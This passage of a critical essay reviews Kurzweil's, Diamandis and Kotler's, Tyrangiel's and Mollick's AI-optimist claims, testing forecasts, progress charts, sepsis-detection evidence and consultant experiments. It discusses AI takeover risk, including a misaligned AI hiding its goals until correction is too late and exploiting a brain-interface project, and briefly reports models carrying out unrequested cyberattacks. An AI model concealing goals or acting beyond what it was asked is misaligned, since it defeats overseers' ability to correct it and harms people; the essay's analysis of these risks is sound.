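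The date must therefore come from a judgement about how much computing is enough, and Kurzweil has made that judgement loosely. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In his 2024 book he gives the same date but writes of "many millions-fold". If the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, closing the gap would take ten doublings, or 13 to 16 years on his own curve.

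### From cheap computing to capable AI

Kurzweil uses the General Problem Solver, an early AI program from 1959, to explain why cheap computing matters to AI. The program tried to prove statements by combining basic rules. With ten possible rules at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible proofs. A 1959 computer performed about 100,000 operations per second, so at one operation per proof it would have needed about 30 million years to try them all, while a Google cloud machine of 2023 would need about four seconds.

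Speed was not enough, however, because the rules programmers wrote to capture expert knowledge interfered with one another. A set of n rules has 2^n − 1 possible combinations, any of which might go wrong. Ten rules give 1,023 combinations and a hundred give more than 10^30, so eventually each repair causes more than one new fault. Kurzweil calls this the "complexity ceiling". Neural networks, the method behind today's large language models, avoid it because they adjust their own connections as they learn from examples. This takes huge amounts of computation, and they began to work as its price fell.

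This account is persuasive, and it explains why AI capability has risen with computing power. But Kurzweil acknowledges that a network can become a "black box" that gives the right answer without anyone knowing how it found it, and he says it remains to be seen how well researchers' efforts at transparency will work as networks grow. This lack of understanding is a large part of step 2 of the misalignment argument.

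Cheaper computing explains only part of the recent progress. Honigmann cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that AI improves by a factor of just over four each year, while a 16-month doubling time gives a factor of about 1.7. The rest has to come from bigger budgets and better methods. Budgets cannot grow faster than the economy for long, and better methods need not keep arriving at the same pace.

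Kurzweil sometimes writes as if progress in general followed the price of computing. In his summary, he says the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. The formula gives about that figure if everything advances with a doubling time of 19 months, but houses, vaccines and court systems plainly don't advance that fast.

### Four forecasts

Kurzweil's forecasts form a chain, and the curve supports some links much better than others.

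| Forecast | Date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at every skill | 2029 | The computing curve, plus a judgement that methods will keep up |
| Diligent people gain at least a year of life expectancy per year | 2029–2035 | Expectations about AI in medicine |
| Nanorobots connect the brain to the cloud | Late 2030s | An engineering proposal |
| People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence | 2045 | Cheap computing and the success of the brain connection |

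The first forecast, for 2029, has aged well. Kurzweil made it in 1999, and he recalls that Stanford University then held a conference at which 80% of the experts expected human-level AI to take at least a century. He also cites a 2018 survey in which experts' combined estimate was around 2060. Estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus reached 2029 in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so his date falls between the two. Models such as GPT-6 Astra now carry out complex cyberattacks that nobody requested, which also makes 2029 look less eccentric.

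Whether Kurzweil is right may depend on which test is used. He originally forecast that an AI would pass a *Turing test*, meaning that judges exchanging written messages with a machine and with people could not tell which was which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most. But he also promises AI that is "better than all humans" at "every skill possessed by any human", as quoted in a *New York Times* review by Nathaniel Rich that the blog post *New Book* reprints. An AI could pass a Turing test and still lack some human skills, such as repairing a boiler.

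#### Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil's third forecast is that robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s. Without surgery, they would wirelessly connect the upper layers of the *neocortex*, the brain's outer part, to artificial neurons in the cloud. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Sam Kean accepts that impressive implants exist, including some that partly replace a structure the brain uses for memory. But he says that they require long, invasive operations and that nobody has invented the robots that would make surgery unnecessary.

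The number of neurons scientists can record at once has grown far more slowly than computing power. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that it had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The first implant Neuralink put in a patient, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Suppose each electrode follows one neuron and a useful merger needs just 1% of the cortex, or 160 million neurons. Getting from 1,024 to 160 million takes about 17 doublings. Engineers would have to double the count every ten months to finish by 2038, and at the historical rate they would need about 120 years.

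Nanorobots might break that trend, as neural networks overcame the limits of hand-written rules, but then the forecast depends on an invention and is no longer an extrapolation.

Kean raises a further difficulty, which more electrodes would not solve. Kurzweil describes how IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had "universal suffrage" as its third guess for a clue about an elected body with 736 members. He concludes that its processing was quite alien to human thought. Kean asks why a brain joined to something so different should produce better thinking rather than a jumble. Engineers would need to translate between the two, and Kurzweil admits that people have only a vague idea of how human cognition works.

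#### Curing ageing

Kurzweil's second forecast is that people who look after their health will reach *longevity escape velocity* between 2029 and 2035. At that point, medical progress would give them back twelve months for each year they live, so their remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. He estimates that they already get back about four months a year. If medical progress followed the computing curve, going from four months to twelve would take only about two years, so even he does not assume that medicine keeps pace with chips.

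US life expectancy rose by roughly one year between 2005 and 2023, or about three weeks per calendar year, which is far less than four months. The comparison is rough, because the average includes drug overdoses and the after-effects of the pandemic, and Kurzweil means only careful people. Still, Kurzweil writes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005, and the small rise in life expectancy suggests that cheaper biological data lengthens lives slowly.

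Kurzweil's main example is Moderna's Covid vaccine, whose sequence he says the company found in two days with the help of AI. US regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later, because researchers first had to give it to tens of thousands of people and wait for the results. Eleven months was extremely fast for a vaccine, yet finding the sequence took less than 1% of that time. Trials of a drug against ageing would last much longer, since the participants have to grow older before anyone knows whether it works. Kean makes the general point with farming, where there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes".

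Kurzweil replies that AI will simulate biology and test billions of molecules digitally. He cites AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins when scientists had established only about 170,000. Such simulation will probably help researchers choose better drug candidates, but it can't replace a trial until researchers have used trials to show that it predicts what happens in real patients.

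### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil presents his past successes as a reason to trust him. Rich lists several of them. In the late 1980s Kurzweil forecast that anyone would be able to use a worldwide information network within about ten years. He also forecast that people would be reaching it from mobile devices by about 2000. In 2018 he predicted that AI would read medical scans as well as doctors within two years, and Stanford researchers achieved this two weeks later. He also predicted, to within a year, when a computer would beat the world chess champion. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* is sceptical about much of the book but concedes that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes".

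These successes are mostly about computers, so they are good evidence for the 2029 forecast but weak evidence about nanorobots. Kurzweil also chose them himself, so, as with Hoffman's list of feared inventions, a fair score would have to count every dated forecast he has made, including the failures. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends, which his smooth curves leave out.

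Kurzweil replies that doubters expect progress to be linear. Adding one thirty times gets you to 30, he says, but doubling one thirty times gets you to about a billion. He adds that people stop being impressed by an achievement once a machine has managed it. In October 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio thought that a program that could describe an image was at least two decades away. Google showed one the next month, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was true intelligence. The example is a fair warning against confident pessimism about software, but it has no bearing on how quickly a drug trial can run.

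Critics have made bad forecasts too. The New Republic reported that computation was expected to use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2026, but the International Energy Agency put data centres' share at about 1.5% in 2024.

Rich makes a different complaint, that some of Kurzweil's assurances can't be proved wrong. Kurzweil writes that life will become profoundly better "if" people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that society "will adapt" as the technology spreads. The first statement is close to true by definition, and the second gives no date or measure. Honigmann finds the same weakness in Kurzweil's politics, and calls him a master of every science except politics. Kurzweil answers that the idea of wealthy elites hoarding the new abundance "is grounded in a misunderstanding", and he points to the smartphone as a technology that spread to almost everyone.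 But smartphones spread because companies made money by selling them widely, and a technology that gave its first owners a decisive advantage over everyone else would create a different incentive.

### "Peril"

Kurzweil accepts that catastrophe is possible. In the introduction he writes that if people fail to meet the challenges of AI and nanotechnology, "our very survival is in question". The 20-page chapter "Peril" covers four dangers, which a review in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes in some detail. For protection against each danger, he looks to better technology rather than to giving the technology up. He has held this view since at least 2003, when the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* quoted him as saying that nobody can stop genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and that defences must win a race against the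 dangers.

The first risk is *nuclear weapons*. The world has about 9,440 active warheads, down from 64,449 in 1986. Kurzweil believes that AI could improve command systems and so reduce the risk that a faulty sensor starts a war. The Cato reviewer objects that Kurzweil does not consider the risk of AI starting one. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on whether officers have time to question the system's output.

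*Synthetic biology*, the design of new biological systems, could let someone create a pandemic virus. Kurzweil wants a rapid-response system that would sequence a new virus in about a day and use AI to design a treatment or vaccine soon after. This would be valuable, but as Moderna's case shows, design is the quick part, and the virus would spread during the slower work in factories and clinics.

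*Nanotechnology* raises the fear of "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves by consuming living matter. In an earlier account, Kurzweil (2006) said that an ordinary outbreak would advance slowly enough for people to notice and deal with it. He was more worried about a stealthy outbreak, in which the robots would first spread unnoticed through the whole biosphere, using only one in a thousand trillion of the available carbon atoms, and then multiply everywhere at once. They would then need just 50 doublings to consume everything, which would take less than an hour and a half if each doubling took 100 seconds.

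Kurzweil's defence is an "immune system" of protective robots, known as blue goo. At that speed, these robots would have to be in place worldwide before the attack began. A society that waited to see what went wrong, as iterative deployment requires, would act too late. The proposal also means filling the environment with billions of self-copying machines and trusting that their design has no serious faults.

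The last danger is *AI*, where Kurzweil distinguishes three risks. The first is misuse, where a system does what its operators want, which is to harm people. The other two are outer and inner misalignment, the two ways of failing in step 2, so he accepts much of that step.

The safeguards that the Cato reviewer reports are mainly promises. Kurzweil recommends the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from the Future of Life Institute, several of which call for AI to reflect human values. He also discusses a pledge not to develop weapons that select and attack targets without direct human intervention, and notes that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel have not taken it. Such promises can restrain people who might misuse AI, if those people sign and keep them. They help little with inner misalignment, because a developer can sincerely promise to build AI with human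 values without knowing how.

Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic" because he thinks AI makes the other problems easier to solve. He adds that people should work towards a world in which AI's powers are "equally distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This would guard against a dictator or company controlling the only powerful system, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities. If one person in a million would release an engineered virus given the means, giving everyone the means would enable about 8,000 people to do so. Kurzweil recognised this problem in 2005, when he and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Equal distribution also would not address misalignment if everyone received copies with the same fault.

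### Merger as the answer to an AI takeover

Kurzweil's deeper reply to the fear of an AI takeover is that people will merge with AI, so there will be no separate AI with different aims to take over. EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024) quotes him as saying that computers "aren't in competition with us" and are an extension of people. In a passage quoted by Nautilus about superintelligence remaking the world, he says the AIs will become part of people, "and thus it is we who will be doing those things".

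Kurzweil's own dates weaken this argument. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, but he expects the nanorobots only in the late 2030s. For eight to ten years, AI would be smarter than people and separate from them. If computing per dollar doubled every 16 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in nine years. Kurzweil also predicts that taking humans out of AI development will "unlock stunning rates of progress", so the fastest change could come in the same period.

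Kurzweil says that people will build the brain interfaces with the help of superhuman AI, so it would be hard to avoid trusting that AI before merger could protect them from it. If the AI were misaligned in the way step 4 describes, hiding its goals until it was too late to correct them, a request to design robots for every human brain would give it an excellent opportunity to act on those goals.

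Phones and chatbots make people more capable and might help them supervise AI for a while. A defender could call them the start of a gradual merger, and Kurzweil does expect simple brain interfaces to become part of daily life before the full merger. But a chatbot is still separate from its user, and its goals are still whatever its training produced.

Even if the merger happens, it is unclear whether the merged mind would keep human goals. Kurzweil expects the artificial parts to provide thousands of times more cognitive capacity than the biological parts, and later millions of times more. By his figures, neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, so the artificial parts could take around ten million steps for each biological step. The biological parts might approve decisions they could not check.

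The best precedent for Kurzweil's proposed merger with AI is the brain. The neocortex evolved later than the structures beneath it and far outperforms them, yet much of its effort goes to satisfying the drives for food, safety and company that those structures produce, so a larger and cleverer part can serve the aims of a smaller one. But those parts evolved together in one body, which lived or died as a whole, while a company would train the artificial layers separately. The artificial layers would reliably serve their biological owner's wishes only if developers had already solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. Otherwise, the merger would make a misaligned AI part of the person's mind.

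Kurzweil expects merging with AI to help people live by their values. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that once people have copied their brains onto a digital medium, "our behaviors can align with our values". The ability to edit one's own mind might help someone who wants to be less cruel or to overcome an addiction. But it would also let that person, or whoever controlled the software, change the person's values.

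Bill Hibbard raised another problem when he reviewed the previous book in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). Kurzweil had written that AI embedded in human bodies and brains would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge with AI first, and the rest later if the first group allowed it. Without regulation, he warned, differences in intelligence between people could become greater than those between people and their pets. He also pointed out that humans control nuclear weapons too, and nobody considers that a reason to leave them unregulated.

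Hibbard complained that Kurzweil described the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but said little about those of AI. "Peril" partly fills that gap with its three AI risks. In 2005 Kurzweil also wrote that no purely technical strategy could contain a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's measures. Hibbard proposed designing AI whose goals would not lead it to evade them. Anyone who planned to connect a brain to a more intelligent AI would also need it to be designed this way.

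## The abundance books' progress charts and reported cases

Cheaper computing does not by itself make anyone healthier or better fed. Kurzweil tries to link it to better lives in the fourth chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", which has charts of literacy, electricity, life expectancy, poverty, violence and democracy. Diamandis and Kotler rely on the same kind of chart in *We Are as Gods*. These charts cover billions of people but don't show what caused the improvement. In *AI for Good*, Tyrangiel instead reports on particular people who use AI to solve particular problems. These cases suggest a cause, but each needs checking against other explanations.

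### From cheap technology to abundance

Diamandis and Kotler call a technology "exponential" if its performance regularly doubles while its price falls. In the first chapter of *We Are as Gods*, they argue that once engineers can express a technology in computer code, it "jumps onto the back of Moore's law" and speeds up along with chips. They say progress accelerates again when several such technologies combine.

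Their main example is PRIMA, an implant for people blinded by macular degeneration. A camera mounted on glasses sends infrared light to a two-millimetre chip behind the retina, and the chip stimulates the neurons that still work. In a European trial, average eyesight rose from 20/450 to 20/160, just better than the US threshold for legal blindness (20/200). The authors write that all 32 people improved by 23 letters on the eye chart. The published results were good but less uniform. Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people, and 26 of the 32 tested a year later had a meaningful improvement.

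In the last step to abundance, benefits multiply. In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, their summary of the book, Kotler and Diamandis say that clean water reduces disease, helps children survive and frees women from heavy labour, while a smartphone brings banking, education and small loans. Evidence supports parts of this. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that mobile money had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

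But physical goods rarely get cheaper as fast as computing. Diamandis, in *Proof of Abundance… And How to Survive It*, notes that a lithium battery cost $10,000 in 1991 and costs less than $100 today (presumably per kilowatt-hour). That hundredfold fall over 35 years means the price halved about every five years, while by Kurzweil's figures the price of computing halves every 16 months. Some important services have become more expensive, such as US hospital care and university tuition, whose prices have outpaced inflation for decades.

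In *When Brilliant Plans Meet Messy Reality*, Frey (2026), a futurist who admires Diamandis, reviews "Solve Everything", a plan by Diamandis and Alexander Wissner-Gross to solve nearly every major human problem by 2035. Frey argues that medicine might not get cheaper as intelligence does, because regulation, money and politics hold it back more than a shortage of ideas does. Faster discovery would not remove those obstacles.

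Diamandis also counts diamonds as proof of abundance. A two-carat diamond grown in a laboratory now costs less than $1,000, while a natural one costs at least $22,000. But the stones are chemically identical, so buyers of natural diamonds pay the difference for rarity, which technology cannot supply.

### What the charts measure

The appendices of *We Are as Gods* contain 30 pages of charts headed "Proof of Abundance" and 10 on abundance's dark side. In their summary, Kotler and Diamandis report that over the past two decades more than 200 million people escaped extreme poverty, more than a billion gained electricity and more than two billion gained safe drinking water. The poverty figure is too low, since by the World Bank's count the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by well over 500 million since 2005.

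Their figures for phones are too generous. They count 5.5 billion people online in 2025 but more than seven billion smartphone owners, which would mean that at least 1.5 billion people own smartphones and never go online. The larger number is probably a count of subscriptions. They also calculate that a modern phone's functions would have cost $7.1 million in the 1980s, and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires. But a phone's owner can't trade it for a house or an operation. Diamandis has made a bolder version of the claim. The Greek news site Newsbomb reports in *Το 2031 θα ζούμε όλοι σαν εκατομμυριούχοι* ("In 2031 we will all live like millionaires") that he expects most of humanity to have, by that year, the quality of life that a household income above $1 million buys today.

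The choice of measure and starting date can change how much progress a figure shows. Claus Volko's 2026 review of *We Are as Gods* mentions charts showing a growing share of people living in democracies. That share did grow over the twentieth century, but the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, found that 72% of people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. Diamandis also celebrates that renewables make up 49.4% of the world's electricity capacity, but they generate only about a third of its electricity, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night.

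Even so, children are far more likely to survive than they were a century ago, and people live much longer. It is harder to explain why. When asked about a critic in *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, Diamandis pointed to these gains and asked whether people had become smarter or found better politicians. He called technology "the only force that takes scarcity and makes it abundant".

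The end of smallpox suggests that progress depends on more than technology. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in 1977. Freeze-dried vaccine and a better needle helped, and so did an international campaign, backed by the United States and the Soviet Union, that traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. Much of the fall in extreme poverty took place in China, after the government let farmers sell surplus crops and opened the country to trade. Technology was necessary in both cases but not sufficient. Diamandis concedes part of this when he writes that institutions decide who captures abundance.

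### What remains hard

Kotler and Diamandis trace the mismatch between ancient brains and modern technology to the way the brain makes predictions. When the world changes faster than the brain can update its predictions, people suffer stress, scattered attention and eventually burnout. Kotler calls this "exponential leadership syndrome", his own term, not a medical diagnosis. He recommends curiosity, ways to tell good information from bad, and collaboration.

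They also worry about meaning. Danaylov (2026), in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, describes the book's use of Universe 25, an experiment in which John Calhoun kept mice with unlimited food and water and no predators. The population boomed and then died out, which Danaylov blames on a lack of challenge and meaning. Crowding is at least as good an explanation, because the mice could not leave and numbered about 2,200 at their peak. The experiment had one colony and no comparison group, so it cannot show which explanation is right, and mice are a weak guide to what people do with free time.

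Volko says the chapter on the dark side covers terrorists' misuse of technology. The authors' summary adds polarisation, carbon emissions and unemployment, and argues that such problems require cooperation on a scale that people rarely sustain. Their example is the pandemic, when scientists shared data across borders and regulators sped up approvals, but the cooperation soon faded. This serious point applies equally to a negotiated slowdown in AI.

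That list does not include an AI system that pursues the wrong goals. In *The Case for AI Optimism with Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler* (The Next Big Idea, 2026), Diamandis said he was worried about "human stupidity", not artificial intelligence. He expects AI to supply wisdom by simulating billions of possible outcomes and picking the best. But which outcome ranks as best depends on the system's goal, and step 2 of the misalignment argument is that developers cannot reliably choose that goal.

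Diamandis and Kotler prefer to explain why people are afraid. According to Altucher, in *The Next Big Pandemic*, Diamandis speaks of a coming pandemic of fear, shaped by films such as *The Terminator*. Kotler adds that evolution gave people a *negativity bias*, which makes them notice and remember threats more readily than good news. He cites a study of the website Upworthy in which each negative word in a headline raised the click rate by two to three per cent.

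This is a good reason to distrust the general gloom of the news, but a fear's origin doesn't determine whether it is justified. Kotler's explanation also supports some caution. He says the bias evolved because missing a danger could be fatal, while missing something pleasant made people only a little less happy. The same imbalance exists wherever a mistake could cause extinction.

While speculating about life in the universe on Into the Impossible, Diamandis also called humanity "a transient boot disk for intelligence" (a boot disk starts a computer and is then no longer needed). He said that people would disappear and AI would persist. He was talking about the very long run, and elsewhere in the conversation he said that humanity is responsible for ensuring its own survival. Still, many readers would consider the disappearance of people to be the catastrophe that safety critics want to prevent.

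### Rare disasters and rising averages

In 2023 Diamandis used progress charts to answer fears about superintelligence. Ray Data Co's *1 on 1 With a Doomsday AI* (2023), notes on an episode of Diamandis's podcast, describes his debate with "Nigel", a chatbot trained only on pessimistic news. Diamandis answered its warnings about job losses, control by elites and the risk of extinction by saying that child mortality had fallen from 50% to under 5% and that extreme poverty was declining. Those facts are a strong answer to someone who thinks life is getting worse, but a poor answer on extinction, because living standards can keep rising until a disaster happens.

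Simple probability shows how little a good record excludes. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening each year, whatever happened in other years. The chance of 80 years without one, roughly the period since 1945, is (1 − p)^80. The highest p that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that gives a clean record a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7% a year.

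The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30 years at that rate is

1 − 0.05^(30/80) ≈ 67%.

Eighty years without a catastrophe cannot, on their own, rule out a risk as high as 67%, though they don't show that the risk is that high. A yearly risk of 1% would produce 80 such years about 45% of the time, and the progress charts could then look the same as they would with no risk.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | The same risk over 30 years |
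|---|---|---|
| 4 (about the time since ChatGPT appeared) | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 67% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

Estimating the risk, rather than setting a limit on it, requires a starting assumption. Someone who started by treating every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the probability of a catastrophe within 30 years at 27%. Another standard starting point, which puts more weight on very low and very high risks, gives 15%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption, because the record contains no catastrophes to learn from.

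Kurzweil's chart of falling violence has a similar weakness. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. A few very large wars account for a large share of all war deaths, so a single war after a quiet period can reverse a decline in the average.

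The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that someone survives to keep the record. No one would survive an extinction to record it, which is also a problem with Hoffman's list of technologies. Assuming a constant risk suits AI badly, because there was no superintelligence in the years since 1945, so those years do not test whether people can control one. A new technology could raise the yearly risk, or lower it by improving defences against pandemics and asteroids. The charts do not show which is more likely, so a reader has to rely on arguments about how the technology works.

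### The Cleveland Clinic's sepsis system

Tyrangiel's cases are existing uses of AI. The most important is a system for detecting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs. Sepsis is linked to about 350,000 US deaths a year, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). Doctors can treat it better if they catch it early, so a warning a few hours sooner could save lives.

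The Cleveland Clinic uses software from Bayesian Health that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to those at risk. According to Max Chafkin's *New York Times* review of Tyrangiel's *AI for Good*, the hospital's rate of sepsis deaths fell after it adopted the system, though the software still produced false alarms. Tyrangiel himself suggests that the rate may have fallen because staff were more alert than usual, knowing that someone was comparing their work with the AI's.

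When Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a wider rollout, it said that its earlier efforts, including a dedicated sepsis response team, had already improved survival. It also reported ten times fewer false alerts and 46% more identified cases.

Finding more cases can lower the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital identified 1,000 cases a year, and 150 of those patients died, a rate of 15%. A better detector then finds another 460 milder cases that doctors would have missed, and 23 of those patients die, as they would have anyway. The rate falls to 173 in 1,460, or about 12%. Counting all deaths in the hospital, whatever the diagnosis, would avoid this problem. An independent count would be better still, because the Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*.

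Johns Hopkins researchers produced stronger evidence by running the system at five hospitals over two years. The table compares their results, taken from the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, with those for an older model from Epic, a hospital software supplier. Mind Matters (2021) described a test of Epic's model on 38,455 patients in Michigan.

| System | Share of sepsis cases it caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
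|---|---|---|
| Epic's older model | 33% | 12% |
| Johns Hopkins system | 82% | 38% of those that clinicians evaluated |

The comparison is rough because the studies took place in different hospitals and judged alerts differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress in detection. Even with that progress, there are about three false alarms for every two correct alerts.

The effect on deaths is less certain. According to Healthcare Dive, researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that, among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis, mortality was 19% lower in the first group. But the system had flagged the patients in both groups, so the study did not compare hospitals with and without the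 software.

Doctors may respond faster when the symptoms are obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, which reduces this bias but can't remove the effect of unrecorded ones. Among patients at especially high risk, the adjusted difference was 4.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 8.3.

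Retellings can omit this caution. The medical reference service epocrates wrote that earlier detection across dozens of hospitals came with "a corresponding 18% reduction in sepsis mortality". A fairer test would switch the alerts on at different hospitals in random order and compare total deaths. The test would be worth running because, if such alerts prevented 18% of US sepsis deaths, they would save about 63,000 people a year, and even a quarter of that effect would save nearly 16,000.

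### Kristy Johnson's tool for her son

Kristy Johnson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a son with a developmental disability who communicates with sounds instead of words. Chafkin considers her story the strongest part of *AI for Good*. Johnson collected recordings of nonverbal children from their parents, along with the parents' judgements of what each sound meant, and used AI to learn the connection between sounds and meanings. In *ReCANVo* (2023), she and her colleagues published more than 7,000 such sounds from eight people, with labels such as delight, frustration and request.

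A test on such data measures whether the software agrees with a parent, which is not quite the same as interpreting the child correctly. Parents also know the time of day, what just happened and what their child usually wants, so some of their labels may reflect the situation more than the sound. The software could then learn to answer "hungry" when a recording contains kitchen noise. Common labels can also inflate its score. If 60% of the recordings were labelled "happy", a program that always answered "happy" would be right 60% of the time.

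Agreement with parents is still useful. Johnson may not need software to understand her son, but a new teacher or carer might, and even part of a parent's knowledge would help them. The best test would be whether strangers who use the tool meet the child's needs faster than strangers who don't. Eight people are also too few to show that the tool would work for a child outside that group.

Tyrangiel looked for people trying to do good with AI, so his cases cannot show how often such attempts fail. He does report that some people were disappointed, including pupils who tried Khan Academy's AI tutor.

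### The cost of delay

Optimists can accept all these limits and still argue, as Hoffman does, that caution leads to preventable deaths. The World Health Organization puts sepsis deaths worldwide at 11 million a year. If better AI could prevent 5% of them, each year of delay would mean about 550,000 more deaths. The effects of slower growth also compound. After 30 years, an economy that grows at 3% a year is about a third larger than one that grows at 2%. In a poor country, the difference could pay for many clinics and schools.

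Pessimists have also been badly wrong about living standards. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed millions, but far fewer than he expected, and food production grew faster than the population. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and he lost. Simon was partly lucky, since Ehrlich would have won in many other decades, but the broader record favours Simon. That record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will leave most people poorer.

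Extinction changes the comparison because the possible loss is much greater. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a year's delay that led to 550,000 deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 15,000. If the delay led to ten million deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 800. A defender of speed can reply that a pause may not reduce the risk at all, or can repeat Hoffman's warning about careless rivals.

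The harm from a delay also depends on which AI systems it affects. Hospitals were using the Johns Hopkins sepsis system before ChatGPT existed, and Johnson's tool learns from a small collection of recordings. A pause in training the most powerful general models would not stop either one, though it could postpone cures that only more capable AI would find.

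## Mollick's evidence from workplace experiments

Tyrangiel's cases leave it unclear whether AI caused the improvement, because its users were not chosen at random. Ethan Mollick has helped run experiments that avoid this problem by randomly choosing which workers get AI, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the AI. His evidence of benefit is therefore stronger than a progress chart or a success story. But it covers a few hours of office work, and his reasons for setting catastrophe aside do not come from experiments.

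### The rules and the jagged frontier

*Co-Intelligence* is built around four rules, which Rose (2024), in *Learning to Live With AI*, calls smart and well informed:

1. Use AI to help with everything, to learn what it does well and badly.
2. Be "the human in the loop", who checks the AI's work and supplies judgement.
3. Treat the AI like a person, but tell it what kind of person it is.
4. Assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use.

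The third rule, to treat AI like a person, is the oddest. Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that doing so gets a user "90% of the way there", but that the user must also remember it is software. Rose describes conversations from the book that show why the assigned role matters. When Mollick argued with a chatbot about whether it could have emotions, it called his view narrow and arrogant. When he took a friendlier tone, it said it was sentient. His tone had changed the replies, so neither is good evidence about what the system feels.

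Later chapters apply the rules to AI as a co-worker that takes over some of a person's tasks, a tutor that explains a subject at the pupil's own pace, and a coach that gives beginners feedback as they practise.

The first rule follows from what Mollick and his co-authors call the *jagged frontier*. On the website for *Co-Existence*, Mollick asks readers to imagine a map on which the tasks people find harder lie further from the centre. A wall surrounds everything AI can do well. The wall is jagged because AI does some hard tasks well and some easier ones badly. Winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and drafting a legal brief as good as an expensive lawyer's are inside the wall, while reliably counting the objects in a picture and knowing when to say "I don't know" are outside it.

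The jaggedness leads people into two opposite mistakes. Someone who sees AI do something astonishing may trust it with everything, while someone who sees it fail at something simple may give it up. In an interview with Safian in *كيف تثق بالذكاء الاصطناعي من دون الاستسلام له؟* ("How do you trust AI without surrendering to it?"), Mollick recommends testing an advanced model in a field you know well. He says that the frontier looks more jagged the more you know, and that a person exploring an unfamiliar subject may not notice it. This is a problem for people who use AI mainly for things they can't do themselves.

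### 758 consultants

The best evidence for the jagged frontier in *Co-Intelligence* is an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Mollick and colleagues described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it.

About half the consultants worked on 18 linked tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and writing the press release. Those with AI finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. The weaker half's scores rose by 43% over their own earlier results, compared with 17% for the stronger half.

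The remaining consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet pointed to one answer, while a careful reading of interview notes pointed to another. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The training seems to have made people more willing to trust the tool where they shouldn't have.

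The AI users were wrong more often, but graders rated their written recommendations more highly, whether or not the answer was correct.

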